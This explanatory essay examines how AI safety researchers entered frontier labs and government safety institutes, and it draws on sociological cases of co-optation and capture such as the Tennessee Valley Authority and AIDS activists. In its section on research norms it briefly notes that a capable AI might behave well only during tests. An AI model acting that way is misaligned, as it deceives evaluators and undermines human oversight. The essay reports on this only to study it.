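# AI Safety Researchers Inside Frontier Labs and Government Institutes: Influence, Capture and Exclusion

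## Who were the AI safety outsiders, and which institutions took them in?

AI safety is a research field that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including a loss of human control over it. The field formed in the early 2000s, largely outside university computer science departments and mainstream machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Many people in the field now work in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work in AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, usually without the power to block a release.

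AI safety has no agreed boundary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find this definition in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk. It would include work on biased hiring software or wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, which other researchers had pursued for years before a community called "AI safety" existed. The people who later moved into labs and governments mostly meant something narrower by the term.

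### What they feared

The fear that machines might dominate people is older than the AI safety community. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in a 1960 essay, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, that this might happen as machines grew more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form in a 2003 paper. In his example, someone builds a very capable machine and gives it the harmless goal of making paperclips. Nobody can predict every means the machine will use, and it may turn whatever it can reach into paperclips, including the things people need to stay alive. The machine is dangerous even without malice, because its goal leaves people out and it is capable enough to pursue that goal past the point where anyone can stop it.

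Researchers call the task of preventing this the alignment problem. Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and society who has studied the AI safety community, described its parts on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink: find out what people value, encode those values in an AI system, then test that the system keeps to them in many different circumstances. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000, wrote about a further danger, recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own design and each improvement makes the next one easier. People might then be too late to correct the system.

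### Why machine learning gave the concern little standing

As late as 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues) described AI safety as an emerging community that still faced debate over whether and when its concerns would come true. It had workshops at the large machine learning conferences but no conference of its own. Academics could be harsher in private. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics had written the community off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion.

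Part of the trouble was that safety researchers worried about systems that did not exist, so nobody could test their claims on a real one. Standards of success also differed. Mainstream research, as Navaie (2026) describes it in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, shows what a system can do and reports its average performance, while safety research has to show what a system will not do, even in the worst case and even when someone is trying to make it fail. A score of 99.9% is excellent average performance, but safety researchers focus on the remaining 0.1% because one of those failures might be catastrophic and irreversible. A capable system might also behave well only during tests, which would make a good result hard to interpret. The discipline ranked work by shared benchmarks and had no obvious way to credit this kind of research.

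The community's own habits contributed to its outsider status. Many researchers published first, or only, on LessWrong, a web forum popular with the rationalist movement, whose members try to reason more systematically about belief and action. In a 2023 post there, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to. Speed was a better reason, since even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in frontier AI research, as Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer. But researchers who skip peer review also give up the chance to persuade the reviewers.

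The weakness may persist. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study (an organised attempt to make a system misbehave) of its central claim. The pilot was very small and had only one coder, though the upper limit of Navaie's confidence interval for the true share of papers citing such a check is about 28%. Nine of the ten papers openly discussed their limitations.

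Attitudes shifted quickly after ChatGPT's public release in late 2022. Ahmed recalls that sceptics at the edges of the community suddenly became very concerned. By late 2025, Saphra was calling safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, had risen roughly twentyfold in three years.

### How the community made knowledge

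Ahmed began studying the community in 2022, before that shift. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had kept meeting its members at academic and industry events, and she told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they were tightly clustered but not mainstream. After the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund and began to pay for their work, Ahmed wanted to see how the sudden money would affect an already close-knit and well-placed group.

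The result was an ethnographic study, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), which she wrote with colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The center lists her collaborators as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. An epistemic culture is the habits and institutions that a group of specialists uses to produce knowledge and decide what counts as knowledge. The team studied the recipients of Future Fund grants, the career site 80,000 Hours, and the forums and books from which newcomers learned the subject. Recruits tended to come from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy. In a separate project, the team interviewed people who work on alignment about their daily work and how they can tell they are making progress.

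Three sets of ideas recur in the study. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Longtermism gives great moral weight to people in the far future. The study of existential risk concerns threats to humanity's survival. Ahmed and colleagues contend that the overlapping groups interested in these ideas merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods, and that four activities keep it going.

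The first activity is building a community online, through career advice and web forums. 80,000 Hours ranked causes by how important, tractable and neglected they were, and AI safety scored well because the stakes were enormous and few people worked on it. The site also had a job board where readers could find places to apply. On the forums, people built on one another's posts within days, without peer review. The second activity is forecasting, which turns an open question, such as when AI might match human abilities, into dates and probabilities that people can plan a career around. The third is safety research. The fourth is the prize competition, in which a sponsor offers money for work on a question, drawing in people who might never have considered it.

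Each activity supports the others. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI risk, and takes a job at a technology company that builds large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT). In the evenings the student reads forum papers on how to make those models safer. The student never leaves the community, even while working for a company with products to sell.

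Members spread in this way through industry, universities and policy organisations, and the authors argue that this ensures the community keeps a say in public debate about AI. Ahmed told Overthink that the 80,000 Hours board came to list jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and later at Microsoft and the UK government, as ways to reduce existential risk. The ideas also reached universities through funding. Some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and, by Ahmed's account, regarded the money as just another grant. Jacob Metcalf, a critic of the movement who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, said that non-profits with effective altruist and longtermist ties were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships.

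The study describes the field between 2022 and early 2024. The Future Fund closed when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept growing without it. Ahmed has pointed out that the argument from neglect no longer holds, given the money now going into the subject. She still uses the framework, and the abstract of her talk, Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), repeats the four activities and adds a harsher word, "monoculture". Her interviews show more variety than that word suggests. Most of the people she met were earnest, not all of them called themselves effective altruists or longtermists, and some told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the people. Having a place to discuss the subject without stigma seems to have been one of the main attractions.

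### A space between fields

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, instead treats AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, companies, non-profits and governments trade knowledge, money and standing. It argues that the field's contradictions, which outsiders often mistake for immaturity or deception, are productive because they let people cooperate without first agreeing on what safety is.

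The paper combines three studies. The first examines how technical experiments make speculative risks tangible, for example by reproducing a feared behaviour on a small scale or showing that it is possible. The second maps co-authorship, and the third examines how job advertisements describe a role whose content is still unsettled. An earlier talk with nearly the same title, by the Columbia sociologist Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser, gives more detail on the advertisements. They analysed 168 postings, according to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), and found that employers wanted a paradoxical mix of academic rigour and industry-style innovation, and of independence and teamwork. Employers also expected safety staff to help advance AI while reducing its risks, sometimes with methods that could themselves create risk.

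*What holds AI safety together*, which is also public, appears to be an early version of the co-authorship study. In it, social science doctoral students describe a network they built from 200 papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Two people are linked if they wrote a paper together, and links are weaker for papers with more authors. Each pair on a paper with n authors gets a weight of 1/√(n−1), which is 1 for a two-author paper and 0.2 for a 26-author paper. More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected group.

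Fewer than a tenth of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors with the highest betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had changed sector in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers, but they ranked well below the elite universities for their ties to other well-connected institutions. The labs had taken in safety researchers and then, judging by these papers, worked largely among themselves.

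That last finding is uncertain, partly because the students picked the papers by hand, drawing in part on LessWrong's own list of its best posts and on reading lists by established figures. One commenter estimated that adding the output of the training fellowships would bring the total to 400 or 500 papers. Fellows also often give their university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that they would have to check this.

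Ahmed's account and the sociologists' are easier to reconcile than their vocabularies suggest. Eyal and Thieser took their postings from 80,000 Hours, which Ahmed and colleagues treat as part of the community's infrastructure, so their sample shows how employers address people the community has already reached. A close-knit movement could supply the recruits while the jobs sit between sectors. The disagreement is over the ambiguity of the job descriptions. That ambiguity may well be productive, but it is also convenient for a company that sells models to leave unsettled whether the work makes them safer or more capable.

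### The labs and the institutes

The word "lab" is left over from an earlier period. In 2021, Dean and colleagues could still name both OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, as examples of research labs oriented toward AI safety. Frontier labs today are businesses, and some belong to or depend on much larger companies.

Some of the outsiders founded the labs themselves. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the wider movement and is now among its sharpest critics, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of it, and that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had a fairly long history in the movement before they started the company. Torres also holds that without the movement's ideas almost nobody would be talking about human-level AI today, though that is a guess.

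Governments came to the subject later and from further away. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese bodies and found three common traits. All were technical government institutions, all had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than for AI in general, and none had regulatory powers. Evaluation, meaning tests of what a model can do in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, stood at the centre of their work. Around it the study places three functions:

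- research, mostly empirical, to develop a science of AI safety
- standards, from suggested testing procedures to formal guidelines
- cooperation, which includes passing information between governments, companies and researchers.

*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, cites the same study for a shorter list: evaluation, research and the exchange of information. The institutes' resources varied widely. In 2024 the UK institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while its US counterpart had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

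Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body: the UK, the US, Japan, the European Union, Singapore, Canada and France. Of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office also regulates. According to the UK institute (AISI, 2026), the international network that links them now has ten members, with the addition of Australia, Kenya and South Korea. Kore and Dhawan list some members that have no working institute. They also name India, Germany, Brazil and Israel among the countries where institutes were emerging in 2025. None of these four belongs to the network in its own right.

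### When they went in, and why

The moves into labs and governments overlapped, but the moves into labs began more than ten years earlier. Transformer's history covers most of the early dates below, and Araujo and colleagues cover the founding of the institutes.

- Around 2000: Yudkowsky founds MIRI, outside the universities.
- Early 2010s: researchers with an interest in alignment find posts at DeepMind, which Google buys in 2014.
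- 2016: the computer scientist Stuart Russell founds the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, giving the subject a base in a leading department.
- 2022: DeepMind and OpenAI start turning their research into products and tighten control over what staff may publish. The FTX Future Fund opens and collapses.
- April 2023: the UK announces a Foundation Model Taskforce, which becomes the AI Safety Institute in November. The US announces its own institute the same month.
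- February 2024: Japan follows.
- May 2024: governments launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul, as Kore and Dhawan record.
- 2025: the UK institute replaces "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February. In December, as a UK government press release reports, the network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

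Paul Christiano's career spans much of this list. He worked at OpenAI, left to found the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and by late 2025 was head of safety at the US institute, which had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Such non-profits gave researchers a third option, where they had more freedom than at a company and could work faster than at a university.

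People who chose the labs most often cite access to models. The leading systems are closed to almost everyone except their developers, and Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on them. They may overestimate the benefit, since some lab employees report little more access than academics have. The labs' advantage in resources is clearer. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, which no computer science department could pay for. In its early years, DeepMind also offered dedicated research time and more prestige than a university post on the same subject.

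A third motive was the chance to affect decisions. If the danger lies in a few models built by a few companies, the people who understand it should work at those companies. The essay *Don't just aim for frontier labs* rejects this reasoning because safety also depends on where and how others use a model. Governments made a similar appeal, based on public service. Kore and Dhawan note that institutes cannot match company salaries and have to recruit on duty and impact. The evidence for this motive is thinner than for the other two because it comes more from career advice, recruiters and opponents than from the people who moved. Money is also hard to rule out. Ahmed mentions alignment jobs at Anthropic that pay perhaps $400,000 a year, and a researcher who believes the work is urgent could take one for both reasons without deciding which came first.

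## What usually happens when critics of a science become its insiders?

People's reasons for joining an institution do not determine what happens to them there. Sociologists have followed critics and outsiders into drug regulation, pollution control, farm policy and the energy industry, looking mostly at what their new positions allowed and required them to do. Much of this work belongs to science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology and how the results gain authority. The classic cases do not involve AI, and the people in them were often quite unlike AI safety researchers, but the cases are old enough for their outcomes to be known.

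### Science made for decisions

A critic who joins a government agency takes up a different kind of science. In the 1960s and 1970s the US Congress passed many laws against hazards that people could not detect, such as radiation, toxic emissions and chemicals in food. *Back from the Brink* (2021), by the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff, describes how companies then had to supply expensive information before they could do many kinds of business, and how agencies gained the authority to interpret it. The agencies called in a growing "fifth branch" of scientific advisers to help.

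Jasanoff calls the knowledge these advisers work with "regulatory science", meaning science produced to support policy decisions. In *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science*, Nerlich (2014) found that several writers used the term in the 1980s. Jasanoff's 1990 book *The Fifth Branch* contrasted regulatory science with ordinary research.

| | Research science | Regulatory science |
|---|---|---|
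| Goal | Original and significant findings | Answers that bear on a policy decision |
| Product | Published papers | Studies and data analyses, often unpublished |
| Deadline | Open-ended | Fixed by law, courts or political pressure |
| Standard of proof | Methods that peers accept; statistical significance | Approved protocols; legal tests such as "substantial evidence" |
| Accountability | To professional peers | Also to legislators, courts and the press |

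An academic who finds the evidence too thin can wait for more, but a regulator who waits is also making a decision, because people go on breathing the air or taking the drug in the meantime. Most of those people don't know how the regulator decides. Jasanoff, in *The Practices of Objectivity in Regulatory Science* (2021), remarks that citizens of democracies rely on anonymous officials to know which air is safe and which drugs are tolerable, almost as children rely on their parents.

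Jasanoff (2015), in *Serviceable Truths*, argues that officials should aim for "serviceable truth", meaning knowledge that passes scientific tests and supports a reasoned decision. It must also assure the people at risk that nobody has sacrificed their interests while waiting for a certainty that science cannot provide. US administrative law already takes a similar approach, since it requires agencies to have substantial evidence, not absolute certainty.

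The standard for an agency's reasoning is looser than a scientist's in one way and stricter in another, because the agency has to defend its reasoning to non-scientists. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled on the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. Jasanoff points out that the ruling depended on what Congress had authorised and on the quality of the agency's reasons, and only indirectly on the strength of climate science. If the agency thought the uncertainty was too great for a reasoned judgment, it had to say so openly.

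An AI safety institute does regulatory science when it tests a model to meet a company's launch date. Most institutes cannot block a release, however, so they make no binding decision for a court to review. Their researchers can therefore work under the deadlines of regulatory science without its legal accountability to the people at risk.

### Where the science stops

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" in 1983 for the effort to draw a line between science and everything else. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who presented science as practical and tied to observable facts when its rival was religion, but as the pursuit of theory for its own sake when its rivals were engineers, who were practical too. Both descriptions had some truth, and each helped Tyndall against the rival he faced. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental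 Policy and Science*, states the general finding that no essential set of methods separates science from everything else, and that people place the boundary according to circumstances and strategy.

Jasanoff applied the idea to advisers in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, which argues that advisers draw the line between establishing facts and deciding what to do as they give advice. The textbook view is that this line already exists, with scientists on one side and officials on the other. For example, an agency might ask a committee whether a pesticide is safe. The committee might report how many rats developed tumours at each dose and let officials decide how much risk is acceptable. It might instead recommend a legal limit, which already contains a judgment about acceptable risk. The committee can present either answer as science.

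Scientists who do what Liora Salter called "mandated science" in her 1988 study sometimes say their own work isn't science. One she interviewed described it as "not science, but 'screening'", Nerlich reports. Nerlich also describes a later example, a US advisory committee on skin and eye drugs. Each member was an expert in one discipline, but all of them had to vote on whether a drug was safe and effective overall, a question that belonged to no single discipline.

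A former critic who sits on such a committee gets a say in which questions count as technical. But colleagues may class the critic's main worry as "policy", and the critic then has to drop it or raise it elsewhere.

Scholars differ on how sharply to separate science from politics. Guston reads Jasanoff's research as evidence that blurring the boundary can produce better policy than strict separation. Pohl (2008), in *From science to policy through transdisciplinary research*, cites other work in which Jasanoff judged drawing boundaries indispensable, because decisions under uncertainty might otherwise stall. The positions are compatible if advisers and officials mix facts and values while they work and then agree on a boundary they can defend in public. In that case, an outsider who sees only the public boundary will underestimate how much the advisers decided.

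Guston's own contribution is the concept of the boundary organisation, a body that sits between science and politics. The *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gives three conditions for such a body. It must provide something that people on both sides can use, such as a computer model or a patent. It must involve participants from both sides, along with professionals who mediate between them. And it must be separately accountable to each side.

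The Health Effects Institute shows how this works. In 1977 Congress required carmakers to prove that their vehicles did not threaten public health. This was a heavy burden for the carmakers, and the EPA had little reason to trust the industry's research. Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded the industry and the EPA to each pay about $3 million a year for an independent institute. The sponsors approved appointments to its board, but after that the board acted on its own. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. One committee chose the research and another reviewed it, and the institute printed the reviewers' critique alongside the findings.

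When the National Academy of Sciences examined the institute in 1993, it found that the research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. Both sides could trust the results and still get them too late to use. The workshop's account of the institute is also friendly. An EPA employee wrote it, and Powers co-wrote the report. The organisers described the workshop as a check on whether the idea was plausible, not as a test of it.

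Guston's other example, the Office of Technology Assessment, advised Congress on technical questions. It answered to a board of Democrats and Republicans, which gave it a reason to stay neutral. Both parties respected it until 1995, when a new Republican majority abolished it. Guston thinks they did so mainly as a gesture of thrift. Because the office served both parties without favoring either, neither had a strong reason to save it.

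### Co-optation in the Tennessee Valley

Boundary organisations may bring outside groups into their decision-making to manage them, a practice sociologists call co-optation. Philip Selznick developed the concept in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). According to the definition quoted in *Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964), an organisation absorbs new people into its leadership or policy-making structure to avert threats to its stability or existence. Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, in which the newcomers receive the appearance of authority and some of the administrative work that goes with it, from informal co-optation, in which they receive real power, usually without public acknowledgement.

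Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, control floods, generate electricity and make fertiliser in one of the poorest parts of the United States. It was a new federal agency in a region with established farm leaders and politicians, and private power companies wanted it gone. Its directors promised to work "at the grass roots", through local people and existing institutions.

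Part of that promise took the form of county associations, in which farmers helped run trials of the TVA's fertiliser. The farmers had meetings, offices and duties, but officials kept most of the control over the programme. This was formal co-optation, and it gave the TVA both a convenient way to reach farms and evidence that it was democratic.

The agricultural colleges received much more. They ran the extension services, whose county agents advised farmers, and they had a powerful ally in the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. Together they could have seriously obstructed the TVA's work. The TVA let the colleges carry out its farm programme, and its agricultural staff came to defend the colleges' interests inside the agency.

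The TVA changed as a result. Its agricultural staff opposed other federal agencies working in the valley, among them the Farm Security Administration, which helped poor tenant farmers. The TVA also cut back its plan to keep broad strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. Colleges for black students had almost no part in the farm programme. In return, the TVA gained local support for its larger purposes, including public electricity.

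Critics who use the word co-optation often leave out the influence that co-opted groups gain over the institution. They describe an institution that neutralises its opponents and carries on as before. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) comes close to this reading, describing co-optation as a pernicious method by which leaders invite others to share power while reproducing their own and signalling legitimacy. That description fits the farmers' associations but not the colleges, which obtained policies that the agency might otherwise have rejected. *Missing in Action* (2015) gives more weight to Selznick's account of how interest groups deflect an organisation from its goals.

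Selznick's theory explains why both happen. In Betz's summary, leaders cannot rely on orders alone, so they make concessions and commitments to win consent. The size of the concession seems to depend on what the other party could do if it stayed outside. The colleges could have turned the region's farm leaders against the TVA, whereas an individual farmer could do little. If the same holds for AI companies, safety researchers should get more from an employer when they have scarce skills, allies elsewhere or a credible threat to leave. A title and a seat at meetings are weak evidence of whether they have influence.

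Not everyone accepts Selznick's explanation. *Power Plays* (SUNY Press), a later history of the agency, focuses its account of the early years on New Deal conflicts, policy networks and "ruthless domination". If that is right, the concessions may have depended as much on who won those conflicts as on the agency's need for protection.

The workshop report by Guston and colleagues also discusses the extension services, much more favourably. David Cash studied how farmers in Nebraska, Kansas and Texas dealt with a shrinking aquifer, using more than 80 interviews and a survey of 220 county agents. The agents answered both to an elected county committee and to the state college. They took farmers' needs to the scientists and turned general findings into advice for particular places. Cash considers the system a good example of a boundary organisation. Both accounts may be correct, since they cover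 different periods and regions. But Cash asked whether information passed between scientists and farmers, not which farmers benefited, as Selznick did, and an organisation that is accountable to farmers in general can still hear mainly from those with land and time.

### AIDS activists and the drug trials

The TVA absorbed groups that already had local power. AIDS activists in the United States began with much less power and had to persuade scientists that they were worth listening to. The sociologist Steven Epstein has told their story in the most detail.

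American doctors reported the first AIDS cases in 1981, mainly among gay men. The slow response and the lack of a treatment damaged medicine's authority and gave people outside the profession a chance to be heard. Patients could organise through existing gay and lesbian groups, but they lacked credibility. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) defines credibility as the capacity to win supporters for a claim, have it accepted as authoritative knowledge, and come across as the sort of person who can speak the truth.

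At first, AIDS activists wanted faster approval of experimental drugs. Some set up buyers' clubs to import and distribute treatments that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. More than a thousand people protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988. But there were few drugs to approve, so the activists turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the trials, and held a protest of similar size there in 1990. The protests got officials to listen, but the activists then needed something to say about trial design.

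In autumn 1988, members of the activist group ACT UP stood outside Harvard Medical School with chains and fake blood and gave new students a mock course outline on AIDS. Its topics included whether people in Harvard's trials were real volunteers and why one toxic drug, AZT, took up most of the research. Epstein stresses that the protesters objected to a particular way of doing medical science, not to medical science itself.

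Joubert, in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, summarises Epstein's 1995 article of that name, which identifies four tactics behind the activists' rise:

- They learned the language of biomedicine well enough to take part in technical meetings.
- They presented themselves as the voice of everyone with AIDS or HIV, which researchers needed because trials depend on patients' cooperation.
- They joined moral arguments to scientific ones. Most trial participants were middle-class white men, which was unfair to everyone else and also a poor basis for conclusions about them.
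- They took sides in disputes that researchers were already having about trial methods.

The last tactic gave the activists allies. Some researchers wanted "clean" trials with uniform patients who took no other medicine, while others preferred trials that resembled ordinary treatment. Activists backed the second group. They knew, as many researchers did not, that desperate patients were breaking the rules by secretly taking other drugs or sharing their pills in case some were placebos. A trial that seemed clean could therefore produce muddled data. Martin Delaney, a San Francisco activist, had a personal reason to want patients involved. *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* (Times Higher Education, 1997) recounts that an experimental drug cured his hepatitis but damaged the nerves in both feet. The researchers stopped that trial because of side effects, but Delaney thought the cure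 was worth the damage.

The activists later joined NIH and FDA advisory committees, hospital review boards, drug companies' community boards and a national panel that oversaw AIDS research. Joubert credits their involvement with new procedures for regulating drugs and trials, and with a wider definition of AIDS that included conditions affecting women with HIV. The Times Higher Education review also credits them with a lasting difference to how researchers design trials, run them and recruit patients, but expresses more doubt that they affected the basic research that produces new drugs. Molecular biologists were happy to explain their work, and tended to persuade the activists that they were already doing it the best way they knew.

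In the trials, too, activists and scientists persuaded each other. As activists learned more, they became more likely to accept conventional standards of rigour. By 1994 the Treatment Action Group, whose founders had left ACT UP in New York two years earlier, was urging the FDA not to rush approval of a new drug, saquinavir, without a larger trial. Other activists were appalled. A few years before, the demand for quicker access had united the movement.

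This looks like capture, but the activists also had new evidence. Early hopes for AZT had faded, and in 1993 a large European trial had found that starting it before symptoms appeared brought no lasting benefit. By then, patients had reason to want better data. Epstein argues that the culture of experts encroaches on and transforms the culture of laypeople who engage with it, which is neither the heroic nor the cynical view. Laypeople can be changed in this way even when the experts are right.

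The change also divided the movement. Activists who could discuss trial statistics went to meetings in Washington, and those who could not had to trust or oppose those who did. Joubert writes that the new activist-experts joined the medical establishment and separated from colleagues who had not gained the same credibility. In *Interview with Steven Epstein*, Epstein told Wendel-Hummell and Coulter that these divisions were among the lessons other movements could draw.

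Epstein's later research, on efforts to bring more women and minorities into medical studies, found a less visible drawback. The reform may make research more inclusive but also encourage people to think of differences between groups as biological, which makes health gaps with social causes harder to address. Reformers can get the change they asked for and find that people in the institution have reinterpreted it to fit their existing ideas.

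AI safety researchers resemble the AIDS activists only in part. Many had technical training before they joined a lab or an institute, so they had less to learn. But AIDS patients could speak about life with the disease and could refuse to take part in a trial. Researchers worried about future AI systems had no comparable experience of the harm, and they didn't represent a group whose cooperation developers needed.

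### When industry adopts the idea

Institutions sometimes absorb a movement's technology as well as, or instead of, its people. In *Technology- and Product-Oriented Movements* (2005), the sociologist David Hess examines this process in movements that promote alternative products such as wind energy, nutritional therapies and open-source software. Advocates and small companies develop the alternative together, then large corporations adopt it and redesign it to suit their existing products and systems.

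Many early wind power enthusiasts wanted small turbines owned by households or communities, partly to reduce the power of the electricity companies. Those companies later found that they could own large wind farms themselves and connect them to the existing grid. The technology succeeded far beyond what the enthusiasts could have managed alone, but ownership mostly stayed with the companies. Hess calls this process "incorporation and transformation".

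As a technology spreads, several versions of it compete, and people argue over which is the real one. Hess calls these arguments "object conflicts". The parties disagree about who should own and control the technology, but their arguments are easily mistaken for technical disputes about size or cost. *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology* (Hess) describes the usual result for American movements for sustainability or justice as a "partial victory". A possible AI case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped to develop and companies then used to make chatbots more helpful and easier to sell.

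Hess's account improves on a simple story of co-optation because it follows the technology rather than the people, who might keep all their principles and still see their invention serve another purpose. Its weakness is that almost any technology changes as it grows, and some changes are just better engineering, such as larger turbines that produce cheaper electricity. To show transformation in Hess's sense, one has to identify an aim that the redesign dropped and show that a workable version could have kept it.

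The same problem arises with undone science, Hess's term for research areas that institutions systematically leave unfunded even though the work might greatly benefit the public. Researchers who notice such gaps may form what Hess calls a scientific counterpublic, working with advocacy groups and citizens to get the research done. In Hess's view, as industry's influence on science has grown, scientists and regulators have also become more responsive to patients, users and social movements, though this does not necessarily offset industry's influence.

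Every field has more proposals than money, so an unfunded project counts as undone science only if it is part of a pattern and there is some reason for the pattern, such as the harm a bad answer would do to the institution. When insiders stop working on a field's awkward questions, the gap can also be hard to see, because they are the people best able to describe it.

### Telling the outcomes apart

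Influence, capture, narrowing and the creation of new outsiders all appear in these cases, often together. The AIDS activists changed clinical trials, adopted some of the scientists' standards and left part of their movement behind. Judging only whether they won or sold out would miss most of this. Even a more careful verdict faces two difficulties.

People who join an institution already differ from those who stay out. Harcourt Morgan, the director who oversaw the TVA's farm policy, had been president of the University of Tennessee and so already shared the colleges' point of view. An AI company may likewise hire safety researchers who already believe that it can build powerful systems safely. If they later sound more optimistic than researchers elsewhere, the job may not have changed their views. When the unhappiest people leave, those who remain also look more contented, even if no one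 has changed their mind.

Comparing the same people before and after they joined helps, as does including those who later left. Comparing people who accepted an offer with people who declined a similar one would be better, but such records are rarely public, and the two groups would still differ in whatever led them to choose differently.

The other difficulty is that nobody can observe what the institution would have done without the newcomers. Drug companies and deregulators in the Reagan administration also wanted faster drug approval in the 1980s, so the AIDS activists cannot take all the credit for it. They have a stronger claim to influence over the details of trial design, where they made specific proposals that other powerful groups did not. The same difficulty can also hide influence, because managers who expect the newcomers to object to a plan may never propose it, which leaves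 no decision for historians to find.

Documents can narrow the possible explanations. A memo that records the original plan, an insider's objection and the revised plan is better evidence than anyone's later recollection. A change for which the institution gave up money, time or a competitive advantage is stronger evidence than one it might have made anyway. The table lists such evidence for each outcome, with the innocent or misleading explanation that an investigator would have to rule out.

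| Outcome | What it means | Evidence that would show it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | The institution acts differently because of the newcomers | Dated records of a plan, an objection and a costly change | The institution presents a decision it had already made as a concession |
| Capture | The newcomers' judgment, or public oversight, bends toward the institution's interests | Findings soften when the institution controls pay, access or contracts; testers treat its products more gently than a rival's | People change their minds because the evidence changed |
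| Narrowing | The field drops questions that its hosts cannot use | Papers, jobs and grants cover fewer topics after the move, while outsiders still ask for the missing work | Researchers answered the old questions or found them fruitless |
| New outsiders | People with related concerns lose access and credibility | Hiring, funding and committee seats go to people who share the insiders' background and vocabulary; others seek a hearing and fail to get one | Critics stay away by choice |

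## Have safety researchers changed what the frontier labs do?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic between them stopped training runs, withheld a finished model and postponed the start of another. In the same year, OpenAI dissolved one safety team and put others under a research executive, and Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause. Safety researchers clearly shaped the tests and monitoring behind the interruptions. It is harder to show that they can stop a company from doing what it wants, because most of the costly decisions followed accidents and came under growing pressure from public officials.

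### From a test result to a decision

Most frontier labs have published their own safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the features these frameworks share, including a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards against it are ready.

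OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

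Staff test a model for these capabilities and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which recommends safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets executives approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI can also lower its requirements under a clause, quoted by AiNews, that allows it to adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

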